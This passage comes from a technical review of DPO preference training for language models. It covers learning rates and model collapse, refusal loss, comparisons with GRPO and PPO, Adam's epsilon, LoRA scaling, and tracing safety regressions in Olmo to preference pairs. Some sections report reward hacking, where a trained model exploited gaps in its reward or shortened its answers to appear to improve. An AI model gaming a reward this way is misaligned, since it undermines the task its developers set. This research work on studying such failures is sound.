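| HH-RLHF, harmless | 0.527 | 0.378 | 2.662 |
| BeaverTails, harmless | 0.529 | 0.392 | 3.520 |

Mistral-7b lost more than half of its BBH score when trained on harmless pairs from HH-RLHF, but its toxicity score improved. When trained on helpful pairs from BeaverTails, it kept its BBH and MMLU scores, but its toxicity score fell sharply. Neither run therefore shows ability and safety collapsing together. When Thakkar and colleagues used ordinary LoRA, the toxicity score again fell sharply with helpful pairs, with a score of −9.369. The decline with harmless pairs was much smaller under LoRA, at 0.641 instead of −3.701.

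Thakkar and colleagues suggest that a model without instruction tuning provides a poor implicit reward. The instruction-tuned version stayed stable under the same settings, which supports this suggestion. The dataset also matters, since many of the chosen responses in HH-RLHF decline to answer, and a model that learns to decline could fail reasoning tasks it can still solve.

A learning rate of 5e-5 may also have been too high for Mistral-7b in particular. Thakkar and colleagues tuned two LoRA settings but report no search over learning rates, so their results cannot rule this out. They measured toxicity and the success of attacks instead of a refusal rate.

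### What no study here isolates

None of these four studies shows what changing the DPO learning rate alone does to both refusal and general ability. Lu and colleagues came closest, but for their lower learning rate they report refusal and over-refusal without scores for general ability. Razin and colleagues tried five learning rates but report refusal rates for only one. The other two studies measured both safety and ability, but used a single learning rate for each model.

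By contrast, the experiment described earlier that found a collapse on MATH-500 isolated the learning rate but measured no refusals. Even together, the two kinds of result don't show that a run which destroys mathematical ability must also destroy refusal. In the runs by Lu and colleagues, refusal fell a long way while the ability scores stayed level. This suggests that refusal may decline before ability does, at least in a small model whose ability scores had little room to fall.

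A direct test would train several copies of the same instruction-tuned model at learning rates from about 1e-7 to 1e-5, keeping the preference pairs and number of steps fixed. The test should be repeated on at least two datasets, because pairs of similar refusals and pairs that contrast a refusal with a harmful answer push the model in different directions. A high rate might make the model comply with harmful requests after training on one dataset and over-refuse after training on the other, and averaging the results could hide both failures.

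### Why incoherent text can look safe

Such a test would also have to recognise incoherent output, which common safety scores can misread. Suppose five models each receive 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. One scoring program counts harmful answers, and another counts refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry":

| Model's behaviour | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests | Useful answers to harmless requests |
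|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses only harmful requests | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Complies with everything | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Writes random words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeats an apology without end | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The model that writes random words gets a perfect score for harmful answers, because nonsense contains no harmful help, and a perfect score for over-refusal. Its refusal rate of zero could wrongly suggest that it now complies with dangerous requests. Distinguishing the model that repeats an apology from one that politely refuses everything requires a separate measure of coherence, because all four scores are the same for both.

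Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used both kinds of scoring. They measured the success of attacks with Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe, and identified over-refusal with a list of phrases. To check the classifier, five of the researchers labelled 1,000 responses, with three labels for each. They agreed with Llama-Guard 78% of the time and with one another 75% of the time. But their instructions defined a safe response as one without information that someone could use for harm, so nonsense would count as safe. The agreement between people and the classifier therefore does not show whether the safe responses made sense.

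Their evaluation offered some protection against missing a collapse, because the model had to write out its MMLU answers and would have scored badly if it wrote nonsense. Tests with fixed options offer less protection, because many of them only compare the probabilities the model gives to the options. A model can rank those options correctly and still become incoherent when it writes a few hundred tokens.

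Phrase matching may also count a model that often begins with "I'm sorry" as refusing even when it goes on to answer, as Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues acknowledge. Lu and colleagues faced the same problem because they looked for ten phrases in the first 300 characters of each response. They checked the method against WildGuard, a model trained to recognise refusals by their meaning, and the two agreed on 97% to 99% of responses.

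That check makes it unlikely that polite openings caused the difference between the web and safety copies. It does not test for incoherence, because both methods would count random words as non-refusals. The main refusal tests also stopped each response after 64 tokens, too early to catch a model that starts well but later rambles or repeats itself.

The toxicity scores in the study by Thakkar and colleagues need the same caution. When Mistral-7b lost more than half of its BBH score, the rating model scored its text as less toxic. That might reflect careful answers, constant refusals or text too incoherent to be offensive. Reading a sample of the responses would settle the question, as would rating the same responses for both coherence and toxicity.

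## Is DPO more fragile than reinforcement learning?

Several of the DPO runs described so far badly damaged a model, but many practitioners regard DPO as more stable than reinforcement learning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, describes it as much simpler to implement than RLHF with PPO and more stable to train.

Calling DPO "more fragile" could mean that it fails more often, fails in different ways, or works over a narrower range of learning rates. The evidence supports only the claim that it fails in different ways. Studies that ran both methods on the same task disagree about which fails more often, and none varied the learning rate of both enough to compare their ranges.

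Most of these studies used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and bases each response's advantage on how its reward compares with the group's average, so it needs no critic.

### DPO and GRPO on the same tasks

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with both methods on two tasks. For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and DPO learned from pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. For requests that people had sent to ChatGPT, a reward model scored the responses, and DPO learned from the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

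In offline DPO, the starting model generated all the responses. In online DPO and GRPO, the current policy generated new ones at every step. In semi-online DPO, an older copy of the policy generated the responses, and the researchers updated that copy every 5, 10 or 100 steps. Every run used a learning rate of 1e-6.

| Method | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
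| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

The first two columns of scores are for mathematics and the last two for chat. Offline DPO improved on the starting model in every test, so its model had not collapsed. It did worse than online DPO, which uses the same loss, so the weakness seems to come from the old responses rather than the loss. Online DPO and GRPO were about equal on mathematics, and each did better on one of the chat tests.

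Despite these scores, Lanchantin and colleagues frequently saw DPO training become unstable and suddenly diverge. These failures may not show in the scores, because the researchers picked the best checkpoint from each chat run. Semi-online DPO was too unstable to use on the chat task when they updated the older copy only every 100 steps, or about three passes through the 1,000 prompts.

This is the most direct evidence that DPO fails more often than GRPO, but it is only an informal observation. Lanchantin and colleagues do not report how many runs diverged, whether those runs were online or offline, or how often GRPO diverged. They also tried more variants of DPO than of GRPO, which gave them more chances to see DPO fail.

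The comparison provides little evidence about the effect of PPO's clipping. GRPO normally clips probability ratios as PPO does, but Lanchantin and colleagues made only one update on each batch of responses, so the clip never took effect.

### Why a larger Adam epsilon might help

Lanchantin and colleagues found that DPO diverged less often when they increased ε, the small constant in Adam's denominator. They suggest this is because of how Adam treats small gradients.

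Adam divides the gradient by a running estimate of its size plus ε. When ε is tiny, this cancels the gradient's size, so even a very small gradient can produce a full-sized step. On a flat part of the loss, the true gradient is close to zero, and most of what remains is noise from the particular pairs in the batch. Adam enlarges this noise, so the policy keeps shifting by sizeable amounts in nearly random directions. A larger ε stops the denominator from becoming tiny, so small gradients produce small steps.

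The table shows how far a parameter with a constant gradient moves at each step, as a fraction of the learning rate:

| Size of gradient | ε = 1e-8 | ε = 1e-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1e-3 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 1e-5 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 1e-6 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1e-7 | 0.91 | 0.001 |

Adam's ε could matter for DPO because a tiny value lets the optimiser offset the shrinking gradient weight σ(−m). With a larger ε, updates shrink as the policy learns the pairs, much as they would under plain gradient descent.

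A simpler explanation is that a larger ε makes every step smaller, as a lower learning rate would. For the mathematics runs, Lanchantin and colleagues set ε to 1e-4 and limited the length of the gradient to 1. If that limit applied to the whole gradient, as is usual, the average gradient per parameter in an 8-billion-parameter model could not exceed about 1e-5, so the average step would have been at most about a tenth of what the learning rate suggests. Lanchantin and colleagues note that a larger ε slows learning, and that a higher learning rate or a looser gradient limit can compensate.

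Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing a run with a larger ε to one with a lower learning rate, with both starting at the same step size. If only the run with the larger ε avoids divergence, the way ε treats small gradients must matter. Lanchantin and colleagues don't report this test or how much raising ε reduced the number of failures. Their chat runs gave good results with an ε of 1e-8, so a large value is not always necessary.

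Other work on Adam gives mixed support. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) shows on a small example that a larger ε can stabilise training, and notes that reinforcement learning tends to use larger values than supervised learning. But *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023) describes loss spikes that become more frequent when most gradients fall below ε, and suggests lowering ε or the learning rate. The best ε therefore depends on the cause of the instability.

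### A clinical task on which reinforcement learning failed more often

Tanna and Jindal (2026), in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, found the opposite pattern. They used LoRA to train three models to answer questions from medical licensing exams in their own words. The reward for GRPO combined a language model's rating, the overlap between the medical concepts in the response and in the correct answer, and a small penalty for repetition. The table shows how many of 500 test questions each model answered with an exact match:

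| Model | Before training | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 56.0% | 68.0% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.5% | 77.5% | 63.0% | Collapsed |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.5% | 57.0% | 64.0% | 65.0% |

DPO did worse than SFT on Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, and better on the third model. Each DPO result comes from a single run. All three DPO models still did better than the original models, so none had lost most of its ability. Tanna and Jindal do not specify whether DPO began from the SFT model. If it did, DPO removed much of what Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B had learned from SFT. Otherwise, DPO improved all three original models, but improved those two less than SFT did.

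Tanna and Jindal blame the rejected responses, which they drew at random from each exam question's wrong options. An arbitrary wrong answer gives a strong model little to learn from, because the model can already identify it as wrong. The learning rate could also have contributed. They set the SFT learning rate for Qwen2.5-7B to a quarter of the rate for the smaller models, but kept DPO's rate at 1e-5 for all three. DPO fell furthest behind SFT on Qwen2.5-7B.

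PPO failed in all four configurations that Tanna and Jindal tried, with learning rates of 5e-6 and 1e-5. The training loss had risen above 28.9 by step 31. The language model that rated the responses gave each one a single score, and the critic had to estimate how much each token had contributed. Tanna and Jindal believe that errors in those estimates grew out of control.

GRPO collapsed on Qwen2.5-7B between steps 250 and 500 at learning rates of 5e-6, 1e-6 and 5e-7, while Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-3B trained successfully at the higher rate of 1e-5. Reducing the learning rate tenfold did not prevent the collapse, so these runs do not show that a high rate caused it. Tanna and Jindal attribute it to the way GRPO includes the KL penalty in its loss, which in theory gives no correction on average when the responses come from a slightly older version of the policy. That could explain why the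 penalty failed to restrain the policy, but not why the smaller models survived with the same kind of penalty.

Tanna and Jindal's set-up was also unusual. They trained on a single GPU with a batch size of one, so a few odd responses could strongly affect an update, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues used batches of 32 or 64. Tanna and Jindal caution that their PPO result applies to their own set-up and not to PPO in general. A 2025 survey, *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, is more favourable to PPO and concludes that it tends to be more stable than GRPO when rewards are noisy and tasks are long.

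In a third comparison, DPO came last. *Learning to Configure Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes training a policy to choose the settings of an AI agent that solves arithmetic problems. PPO reached 85.7% accuracy, GRPO 81.2% and DPO 79.8%. DPO training was unstable because many of the paired settings earned similar rewards, which made the preference labels noisy. The comparison did not test different learning rates.

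Together, these studies do not show that DPO fails more often than reinforcement learning. Which method does better depends on the task, the quality of the preference pairs or rewards, and the batch size.

### How the failures differ

Reinforcement learning scores the policy's current output, so reward should fall if the policy becomes incoherent, a change the offline DPO loss can miss. But a critic can become inaccurate, as apparently happened in Tanna and Jindal's PPO runs, and a policy can learn to earn rewards without doing the task well (*reward hacking*).

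*ProRetrieval* (2026) describes a probable case of reward hacking. GRPO trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write small programs that search an online shop's data. The score peaked at 0.809 at step 300, began to decline after step 550 and had fallen sharply by step 1,200. The model had found poor but valid programs that exploited gaps in the reward. On a similar task with email, GRPO stayed stable for the full 843 steps. The decline came with longer training at the same settings, so it is not evidence about the learning rate.

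DAPO, a variant of GRPO, stayed stable on the shopping task. *ProRetrieval* partly credits DAPO's clipping, which limits increases in probability less tightly than decreases, and argues that this restrained positive updates. That explanation is doubtful, because DAPO's upper limit is looser than GRPO's and so allows larger increases. DAPO's other main change, which gives each training group both good and bad responses, may have mattered more.

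GRPO can also make responses too short. *RPO* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that response length under GRPO collapsed around step 200. After training, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model had dropped by 8.6%.

Lanchantin and colleagues saw a similar collapse in online DPO. On the mathematics task, responses became extremely short when the reference model stayed fixed, and scores on held-out problems fell too. Early in training, the model's short answers had been correct more often than its long ones, so shortening its answers was an easy way for the model to appear to improve. Faster training made the collapse more likely, and updating the reference model during training helped prevent it.

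The type of failure seems to depend less on the loss than on where the responses come from. Online DPO uses the DPO loss but learns from responses the policy generates during training, and it failed in the same way as GRPO. In the mathematics runs, both online DPO and GRPO also made the policy's choice of next token much less varied. Offline DPO showed no such drop in variety, but the researchers measured it on responses that the current policy had not written, so they could have missed a drop.

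### Reinforcement learning at higher learning rates

Reinforcement learning can also fail when its learning rate is too high. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues tested PPO at learning rates from 2.55e-6 to 2.55e-5 on models with 1.3 and 6 billion parameters. Every run above 8.05e-6 diverged unless training also included text of the kind used in pretraining, which made the models less sensitive to the learning rate.

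A higher learning rate does not always cause a collapse. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, Lian (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with PPO at a learning rate of 1e-6 and at a higher one. At the higher rate, accuracy fluctuated more and the policy's choices became less varied sooner, but accuracy also rose faster and reached a higher level.

Kazakov and Javat (2026) describe a much worse outcome in *Structure Over Scale*. They used GRPO to train the Qwen3-8B base model on mathematics, without SFT first. They trained a small set of added parameters, as LoRA does, but with a different structure called QuanTA. With a constant learning rate, the reward peaked near step 200 and fell almost to zero by step 280.

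The policy collapsed even though it was generating fresh responses throughout. Fresh samples show damage only after an update has caused it. The damage may then be hard to repair with GRPO, which learns from differences in reward within a group. If every response in a group gets the same low reward, all the advantages are zero and the group provides no gradient. This run also had no KL penalty to pull the policy back towards the starting model.

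Kazakov and Javat avoided the collapse by raising the learning rate over the first tenth of training and then lowering it to 15% of its peak. They argue that a constant rate keeps the updates large late in training, when the estimated advantages can become unreliable. Lowering the rate also reduces the total distance the parameters can move, so the result does not show whether the smaller late updates or the reduced total movement prevented the collapse. They report that constant rates caused collapse with their other fine-tuning methods too, but they show the reward curve for only one run.

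Other GRPO experiments had no such trouble:

- *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes training models to assign billing codes to hospital stays. A learning rate of 3e-6 consistently worked better than 1e-6, and constant and falling rates performed about equally well.
- *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) reports runs with 24 random seeds on Qwen3-0.6B. Doubling the rate from 1e-6 to 2e-6 raised the main score by about 0.02, and none of the 408 checks during training found that a model had drifted.
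- *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) compares rates of 5e-6 and 1e-5 on Qwen3-1.7B, using slightly outdated responses. Each rate did better on some measures. At 1e-5, loosening the clip made training less stable.

These rates are higher than some that have caused DPO to collapse. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, DPO worked best on a 1.5-billion-parameter model at 2e-7 and collapsed at 1e-6. Those runs used a very small β and long solutions written by another model, so they may not be typical of DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues trained a larger model successfully with DPO at 1e-6, and Ouyang and colleagues' PPO runs diverged at rates that DPO with LoRA has tolerated. The models, data and settings differ too much across these studies to tell which method has the wider range of safe learning rates.

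### Why equal learning rates do not mean equal updates

Even a direct comparison at the same learning rate could mislead, because the learning rate alone does not determine how far the policy moves. In the experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, every run used a learning rate of 1e-6, but the chat runs used a much smaller ε than the mathematics runs, so their average step could have been about ten times larger.

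*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that DPO gives every token in a response the same gradient weight, while PPO can give each token its own advantage. Offline DPO may also train on the same pairs several times. If this makes the gradients more consistent from step to step, Adam will move the parameters further than it would with noisier gradients from fresh samples. PPO often makes several updates on each batch, so a DPO run and a PPO run may take different numbers of steps to process the same number of prompts.

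In reinforcement learning, a learning rate that is safe with fresh responses may be too high with responses written by an older policy. To correct for the age of these responses, many methods weight each one by how much more or less likely the current policy is to write it than the older one was. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a few responses can then receive very large weights and dominate an update. Its remedy automatically lowers the learning rate when only a few responses are contributing much.

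The choice of trainable parameters can matter even within one method. Kazakov and Javat ran GRPO with LoRA at a peak learning rate of 1e-5 and changed only the rank, which sets the size of the added matrices. Accuracy was 73.1% at rank 64 but 4.7% at rank 128, even though they scaled the matrices to keep the first updates about the same size. Doubling the batch size at rank 64 also reduced accuracy, to 8.7%, despite halving the number of steps. Some of the failed runs at larger batch sizes never learned the task, so low scores in these experiments do not always mean a model lost an ability.

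A fair comparison would give DPO and reinforcement learning the same starting model, prompts and source of rewards. Researchers would first find the best learning rate for each method, then test fixed multiples of it, such as 2, 5 and 10, with several random seeds. They would record how often each method collapsed and how far the parameters and output probabilities had moved.

*A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows how much work such a test can require. It compares versions of PPO on five simulated robot tasks using 625 combinations of settings, and finds that some changes to PPO made it depend more on careful tuning. Its performance averages leave out runs that diverged, but a comparison of DPO with reinforcement learning would have to count them, because divergence is the kind of failure being compared.

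## Learning rates and failures reported by model developers

The DPO learning rates that researchers and developers publish range from about 2e-7 to 5e-5, a factor of 250. Four papers from 2026 add to the settings described so far:

- *WildTrace* (2026), on detecting a model's training data, describes a DPO run on Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2.
- *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) covers training models to explain their reasoning more faithfully.
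- *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) concerns models that should state the same facts in every language.
- *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes DPO for mathematical reasoning.

| Source | Model | Training | Learning rate | β | Pairs per step | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | – | 2e-7 (best of four) | 0.001 | 32 | 2025 |
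| Mahadik and colleagues | Qwen3, 4B | – | 4e-7 (best for chat) | 0.01 | – | 2026 |
| *Making LLMs Say What They Think* | Qwen3-8B and others | – | 5e-7 | 0.1 | 32 | 2026 |
| *WildTrace* | Olmo 3 7B | – | 1e-6 | 5 | 32 | 2026 |
| Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B | – | 1e-6 | – | 64 | 2025 |
| Tang | Qwen3.5-9B | LoRA | 5e-6 | 0.2 | 8 | 2026 |
| *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* | Mathematics model | Full | 5e-6 to 2e-5 (searched) | 0.01 to 0.05 | 64 | 2026 |
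| *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* | Gemma 3 12B Instruct | LoRA | 1e-5 | 0.01 | 16 | 2026 |
| Thakkar and colleagues | Four models of about 7B | LoRA, QLoRA | 5e-5 | – | 16 | 2024 |
| Pollanen | Three models of about 7B | LoRA | 5e-5 | 0.0005 to 0.1 | 4 | 2026 |

Every rate in the table is 1e-6 or lower, except those for the LoRA runs and *Controlling Sharpening*. By that standard, 5e-6 is high for training all of a model's parameters, and 1e-5 is very high.

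These DPO rates would be low for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Mahadik and colleagues used 3e-5 for SFT, 75 times their best DPO rate for chat. *WildTrace* used 8e-5 for SFT, 80 times its DPO rate. A developer who reused an SFT learning rate for DPO could therefore far exceed the usual range. SFT may tolerate higher rates because it only raises the probability of given responses, without pushing against others. In the runs by Xu and colleagues, weakening the push against incorrect solutions was enough to prevent a collapse at 1e-6. Some SFT rates are also low, however, and Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) used only 2e-6 in *Pre-DPO*.

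The β of 5 for Olmo 3 is far larger than the other values, probably because it belongs to a different version of the loss. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that the OLMo version of DPO divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens. A β of 5 then gives the same margin as a β of 0.01 in the standard loss if both responses have 500 tokens, or 0.1 if both have 50.

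Some published settings cannot be included in a table of learning rates because they don't give an absolute rate. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) describes training GPT-4.1 mini through OpenAI's DPO service and lists the learning rate only as a multiplier of 1.00. It also reports β as its reciprocal, so a larger number means stronger pressure from the preferences.

### Why LoRA runs use higher rates

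In LoRA, the added matrices B and A combine with a layer's original weights W₀ like this:

W = W₀ + s · B · A

The scale s is fixed. In the Gemma run, s was 2 and the rank was 16, so B had 16 columns and A had 16 rows. Normally B starts at zero and A with small random numbers.

At the first step, Adam changes each number in B by about the learning rate η. A doesn't change, because its gradient is zero while B is zero. Each weight in the layer then changes by s times the sum of 16 products, each ±η times a number from A. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, the numbers in A usually start with a size of about 0.009. Sixteen of them with mixed signs add up to about 0.036, so with s = 2 the weight changes by about 0.07η.

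The first step of full training changes each weight by about the learning rate, η. The first step of LoRA at 1e-5 moves each weight about as far as full training does at 7e-7, which is well within the usual range for DPO. This helps explain why a legal judging model trained with LoRA learned too slowly at 5e-6.

The comparison is rough and applies only to the start of training. As A and B both change, their product can grow faster than either of them. Doubling the scale s has the same effect on the first step as doubling the learning rate. A published LoRA learning rate is therefore hard to reuse without knowing the rank and the scale. Training with LoRA can still damage a model, as the runs by Tang and by Thakkar and colleagues showed.

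### Full training at 1e-5

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* shows that 1e-5 is not always too high for full training. The researchers searched over DPO learning rates of 5e-6, 1e-5 and 2e-5. The lowest of these is five times the rate at which Xu and colleagues' mathematics model collapsed.

Several features of the recipe could have made such rates workable. The β values were 10 to 50 times larger than in the run that collapsed at 1e-6, so the gradient weight σ(−m) would shrink sooner as the log-ratios separated. The researchers also generated the training responses by sampling, and if the samples came from the model itself, the squeezing effect should have been weaker than with another model's solutions.

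The number format could also matter. The training used bfloat16, a 16-bit format that stores only two or three significant digits. If a program keeps the weights themselves in this format, it rounds away a change of 1e-5 to any weight larger than about 0.004. Many weights would then not move, and the actual updates would be smaller than the learning rate suggests. Many training programs avoid this by keeping a more precise copy of the weights, so the explanation applies only if the program used here did not.

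The researchers also used validation data to select the checkpoint, which could hide a run that peaked early and then collapsed. The search therefore suggests that DPO can produce usable checkpoints at these rates, but it doesn't show that training stays stable.

### Warnings from developers

SimPO's developers warn users of their code that a large learning rate, such as 1e-5, can make a model write incoherent sentences or endlessly repetitive responses. They call the learning rate the most critical setting in preference optimisation and recommend trying 3e-7, 5e-7 and 1e-6. They trained their released models of SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, at rates from 3e-7 to 1e-6.

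The developers offer this as practical advice, without failure counts, sample outputs or comparison runs, and it is mainly about SimPO. The SimPO loss has no reference model to reduce the weight of a pair as the policy moves away from its starting point. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) list a small learning rate as one of three things that keep the model from forgetting what it knew, along with varied preference data and the natural robustness of language models. A small learning rate thus partly replaces a KL penalty.

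DPO's reference model adds little protection at the start of a run, because every pair starts with a weight of 0.5 whatever the reference model's probabilities are. The warning is therefore relevant to DPO, although the learning rate at which each method fails may differ. Meng and colleagues found tuning crucial for all the offline methods they compared, including DPO.

Because of this sensitivity, Pan and colleagues searched in two stages. They fixed the learning rate and looked for the best β, then fixed that β and looked for the best learning rate. This takes far fewer runs than testing every combination, but it can miss the best one. If the first stage uses a high learning rate, at which runs with a small β collapse, the search will select a larger β and never test the small one at a lower learning rate, the combination that worked best for Xu and colleagues.

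### A loss of refusal traced to preference data

Harmful changes after DPO can have causes other than the learning rate. In September 2026, Ai2 described how Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, traced part of a safety regression in Olmo to individual preference pairs. After preference training, the model had better general abilities but complied with more harmful requests. Goodfire could look for the cause because Ai2 publishes the preference data, training recipes and intermediate checkpoints.

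Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used preference data to predict how DPO would change a model's output. They first passed the preference pairs through an SFT model and used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to find which concepts each response activated. They expected DPO to make a concept more common in the model's output if it appeared more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones. They then ran DPO on Llama-3.1-8B. Across groups of features, the predictions explained about 90% of the variation in what changed. Predictions about specific kinds of prompt were less accurate, at 58%.

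The dataset, called Dolci, had about 260,000 pairs, including many in which the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) gives examples, several of which present the request as fiction. One asked the model to play a rogue AI looking for a drug dealer in an invented world. After DPO on such pairs, a model helped with a question about illegally modifying a handgun, framed as material for a thriller, that it had declined before the training.

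Bhalla and colleagues found that four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters refused fewer harmful requests after DPO. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, so DPO had made them more compliant in general. Filtering out suspect preference pairs, or correcting for the unwanted concept in the loss, restored some of the lost refusals. The loss correction worked more consistently and kept much of the gain in general ability.

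In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) ran a cleaner causal test on an earlier model, OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. Across 100 responses to each of 120 such prompts, the SFT model almost never complied, while the DPO model complied about 7% of the time.

To find the responsible pairs, Xiao and Aranguri measured how the model's internal activity differed between a compliant response and a refusal. They ranked all 378,341 training pairs by how closely the difference between the chosen and rejected responses matched that pattern. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeating DPO from the SFT checkpoint cut the harmful response rate to 2.9%. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs instead cut it to 1.7%, a reduction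 of 78%.

Swapping labels is more informative than removing pairs, because removal also shortens training slightly, which might reduce harm on its own. Swapping leaves the number of pairs unchanged, so the improvement must come from what the pairs taught. A third study, *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* by Sun, Conmy and Engels, supports this conclusion. It reports that safety-related values in Olmo 3 7B rose during SFT and fell during DPO, and that the preference data alone predicted the changes fairly well.

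In Razin and colleagues' experiment, training made the model more compliant even though none of the preference pairs ranked compliance above refusal. Some pairs in the Olmo data did rank compliance higher, so a model that learned them well would become less safe.

None of these studies compared learning rates. A lower rate might have preserved more refusals, as it did for Lu and colleagues, but it would also have slowed the improvements the developers wanted. Tracing also has limits. When Bhalla and colleagues filtered out examples of objectionable fan fiction, DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write it. They found a larger group of similar examples in the SFT data, whose effect DPO may have indirectly amplified.

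### Does DPO owe its success to tuning?

In *Continued musing on DPO*, a blog post written soon after SimPO appeared, Kyunghyun Cho (not the Cho of *Rethinking DPO*) suspects that DPO's success has little to do with its theory. He attributes the success to some luck, randomness and the tuning of settings, including early stopping.

Cho bases this suspicion on a simplified loss that is zero whenever the policy separates the two responses at least as well as the reference model does. DPO starts with the two models identical, so this loss is zero from the beginning and the policy learns almost nothing. The original DPO loss starts at 0.69, not close to zero as Cho claims, and learning begins at once.

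The published recipes partly support the suspicion about tuning, which does not depend on that argument. Pan and colleagues searched extensively over β and the learning rate. For the Gemma run in the table, they trained for five passes through the data, tested the model every 25 steps and kept the best checkpoint, which amounts to early stopping. By contrast, *Making LLMs Say What They Think* used the same DPO settings for every task without searching. But its learning rate of 5e-7 and β of 0.1 were already conventional, so it may have benefited from other people's tuning.

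Tuning probably doesn't fully explain DPO's good results. In the comparison by Meng and colleagues, DPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, from 26.0% to 40.3%. Picking the best run from a search over settings could not easily produce a 14-point gain if training with the loss had no benefit. DPO also beat six of the eight other preference methods when Mistral-7B was the base model, and Meng and colleagues considered tuning just as important for those methods.

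The Gemma runs all used one random seed, as did the main DPO runs by Mahadik and colleagues, so the role of luck is hard to judge. Repeating the same settings with several seeds would show how often a good result depends on chance.

### Why published recipes hide failures

Developers publish the settings of models they release, and they seldom release a model that writes nonsense. A table of recipes therefore mostly contains runs that worked. Suppose 100 teams try DPO at 1e-5 and the model collapses for 60 of them. Those 60 switch to 5e-7, succeed and publish that rate, while the other 40 publish 1e-5. A reader would see 100 successful recipes and no failures, and could conclude that both rates are safe, even though 1e-5 failed for most of the teams.

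The bias can also make high rates look more dangerous than they are. If most teams copy a rate of 5e-7 from earlier work, higher rates will be rare in the literature whether or not they fail. The table alone does not show whether developers tried a missing rate and abandoned it or never tried it.

Developers could correct much of this by listing every setting they tried and its result. Tang did this for the tool-calling agent, and the configurations that damaged the model showed more about the limits of safe training than the deployed model's settings could have alone.

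## Tests of remedies and warning signs

Earlier sections covered three ways to make DPO safer: weakening the push against rejected responses, filtering out pairs of similar responses and raising Adam's ε. Other remedies stop the chosen response from losing too much probability, redesign the loss for safety training, or change the model that DPO starts from.

A remedy widens the safe range of learning rates only if it prevents damage at rates where standard DPO fails. To show this, researchers would need to train with and without the remedy at several rates and report every result. A better score at one rate is weaker evidence, because standard DPO might do just as well at a different rate.

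### Keeping the chosen response likely

The simplest remedy adds a *likelihood term* to the preference loss:

loss = preference loss − ( λ / |y_w| ) · log π(y_w | x)

Here |y_w| is the number of tokens in the chosen response and λ sets the strength of the term. The term is the SFT loss on the chosen response, so it pulls that response's probability up whether or not the probability has fallen.

Pal and colleagues proposed a more selective version, DPO-Positive, in 2024. Its penalty applies only when the chosen response has become less likely than under the reference model. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, write the loss as

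loss = −log σ( m − λ · max( 0, log( π_ref(y_w | x) / π(y_w | x) ) ) )

where m is the preference margin. They found that models often did better when the chosen response lost a little probability, which DPO-Positive discourages. Their own *budget-controlled regularisation* lets its log-probability fall by δ before a penalty begins:

loss = −log σ(m) + λ · max( 0, log( π_ref(y_w | x) / π(y_w | x) ) − δ )

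To compare these losses, take two policies with the same margin of 0.5 at β = 0.1. One has raised the log-probability of a 50-token chosen response from −42 to −40, and the other has lowered it to −47:

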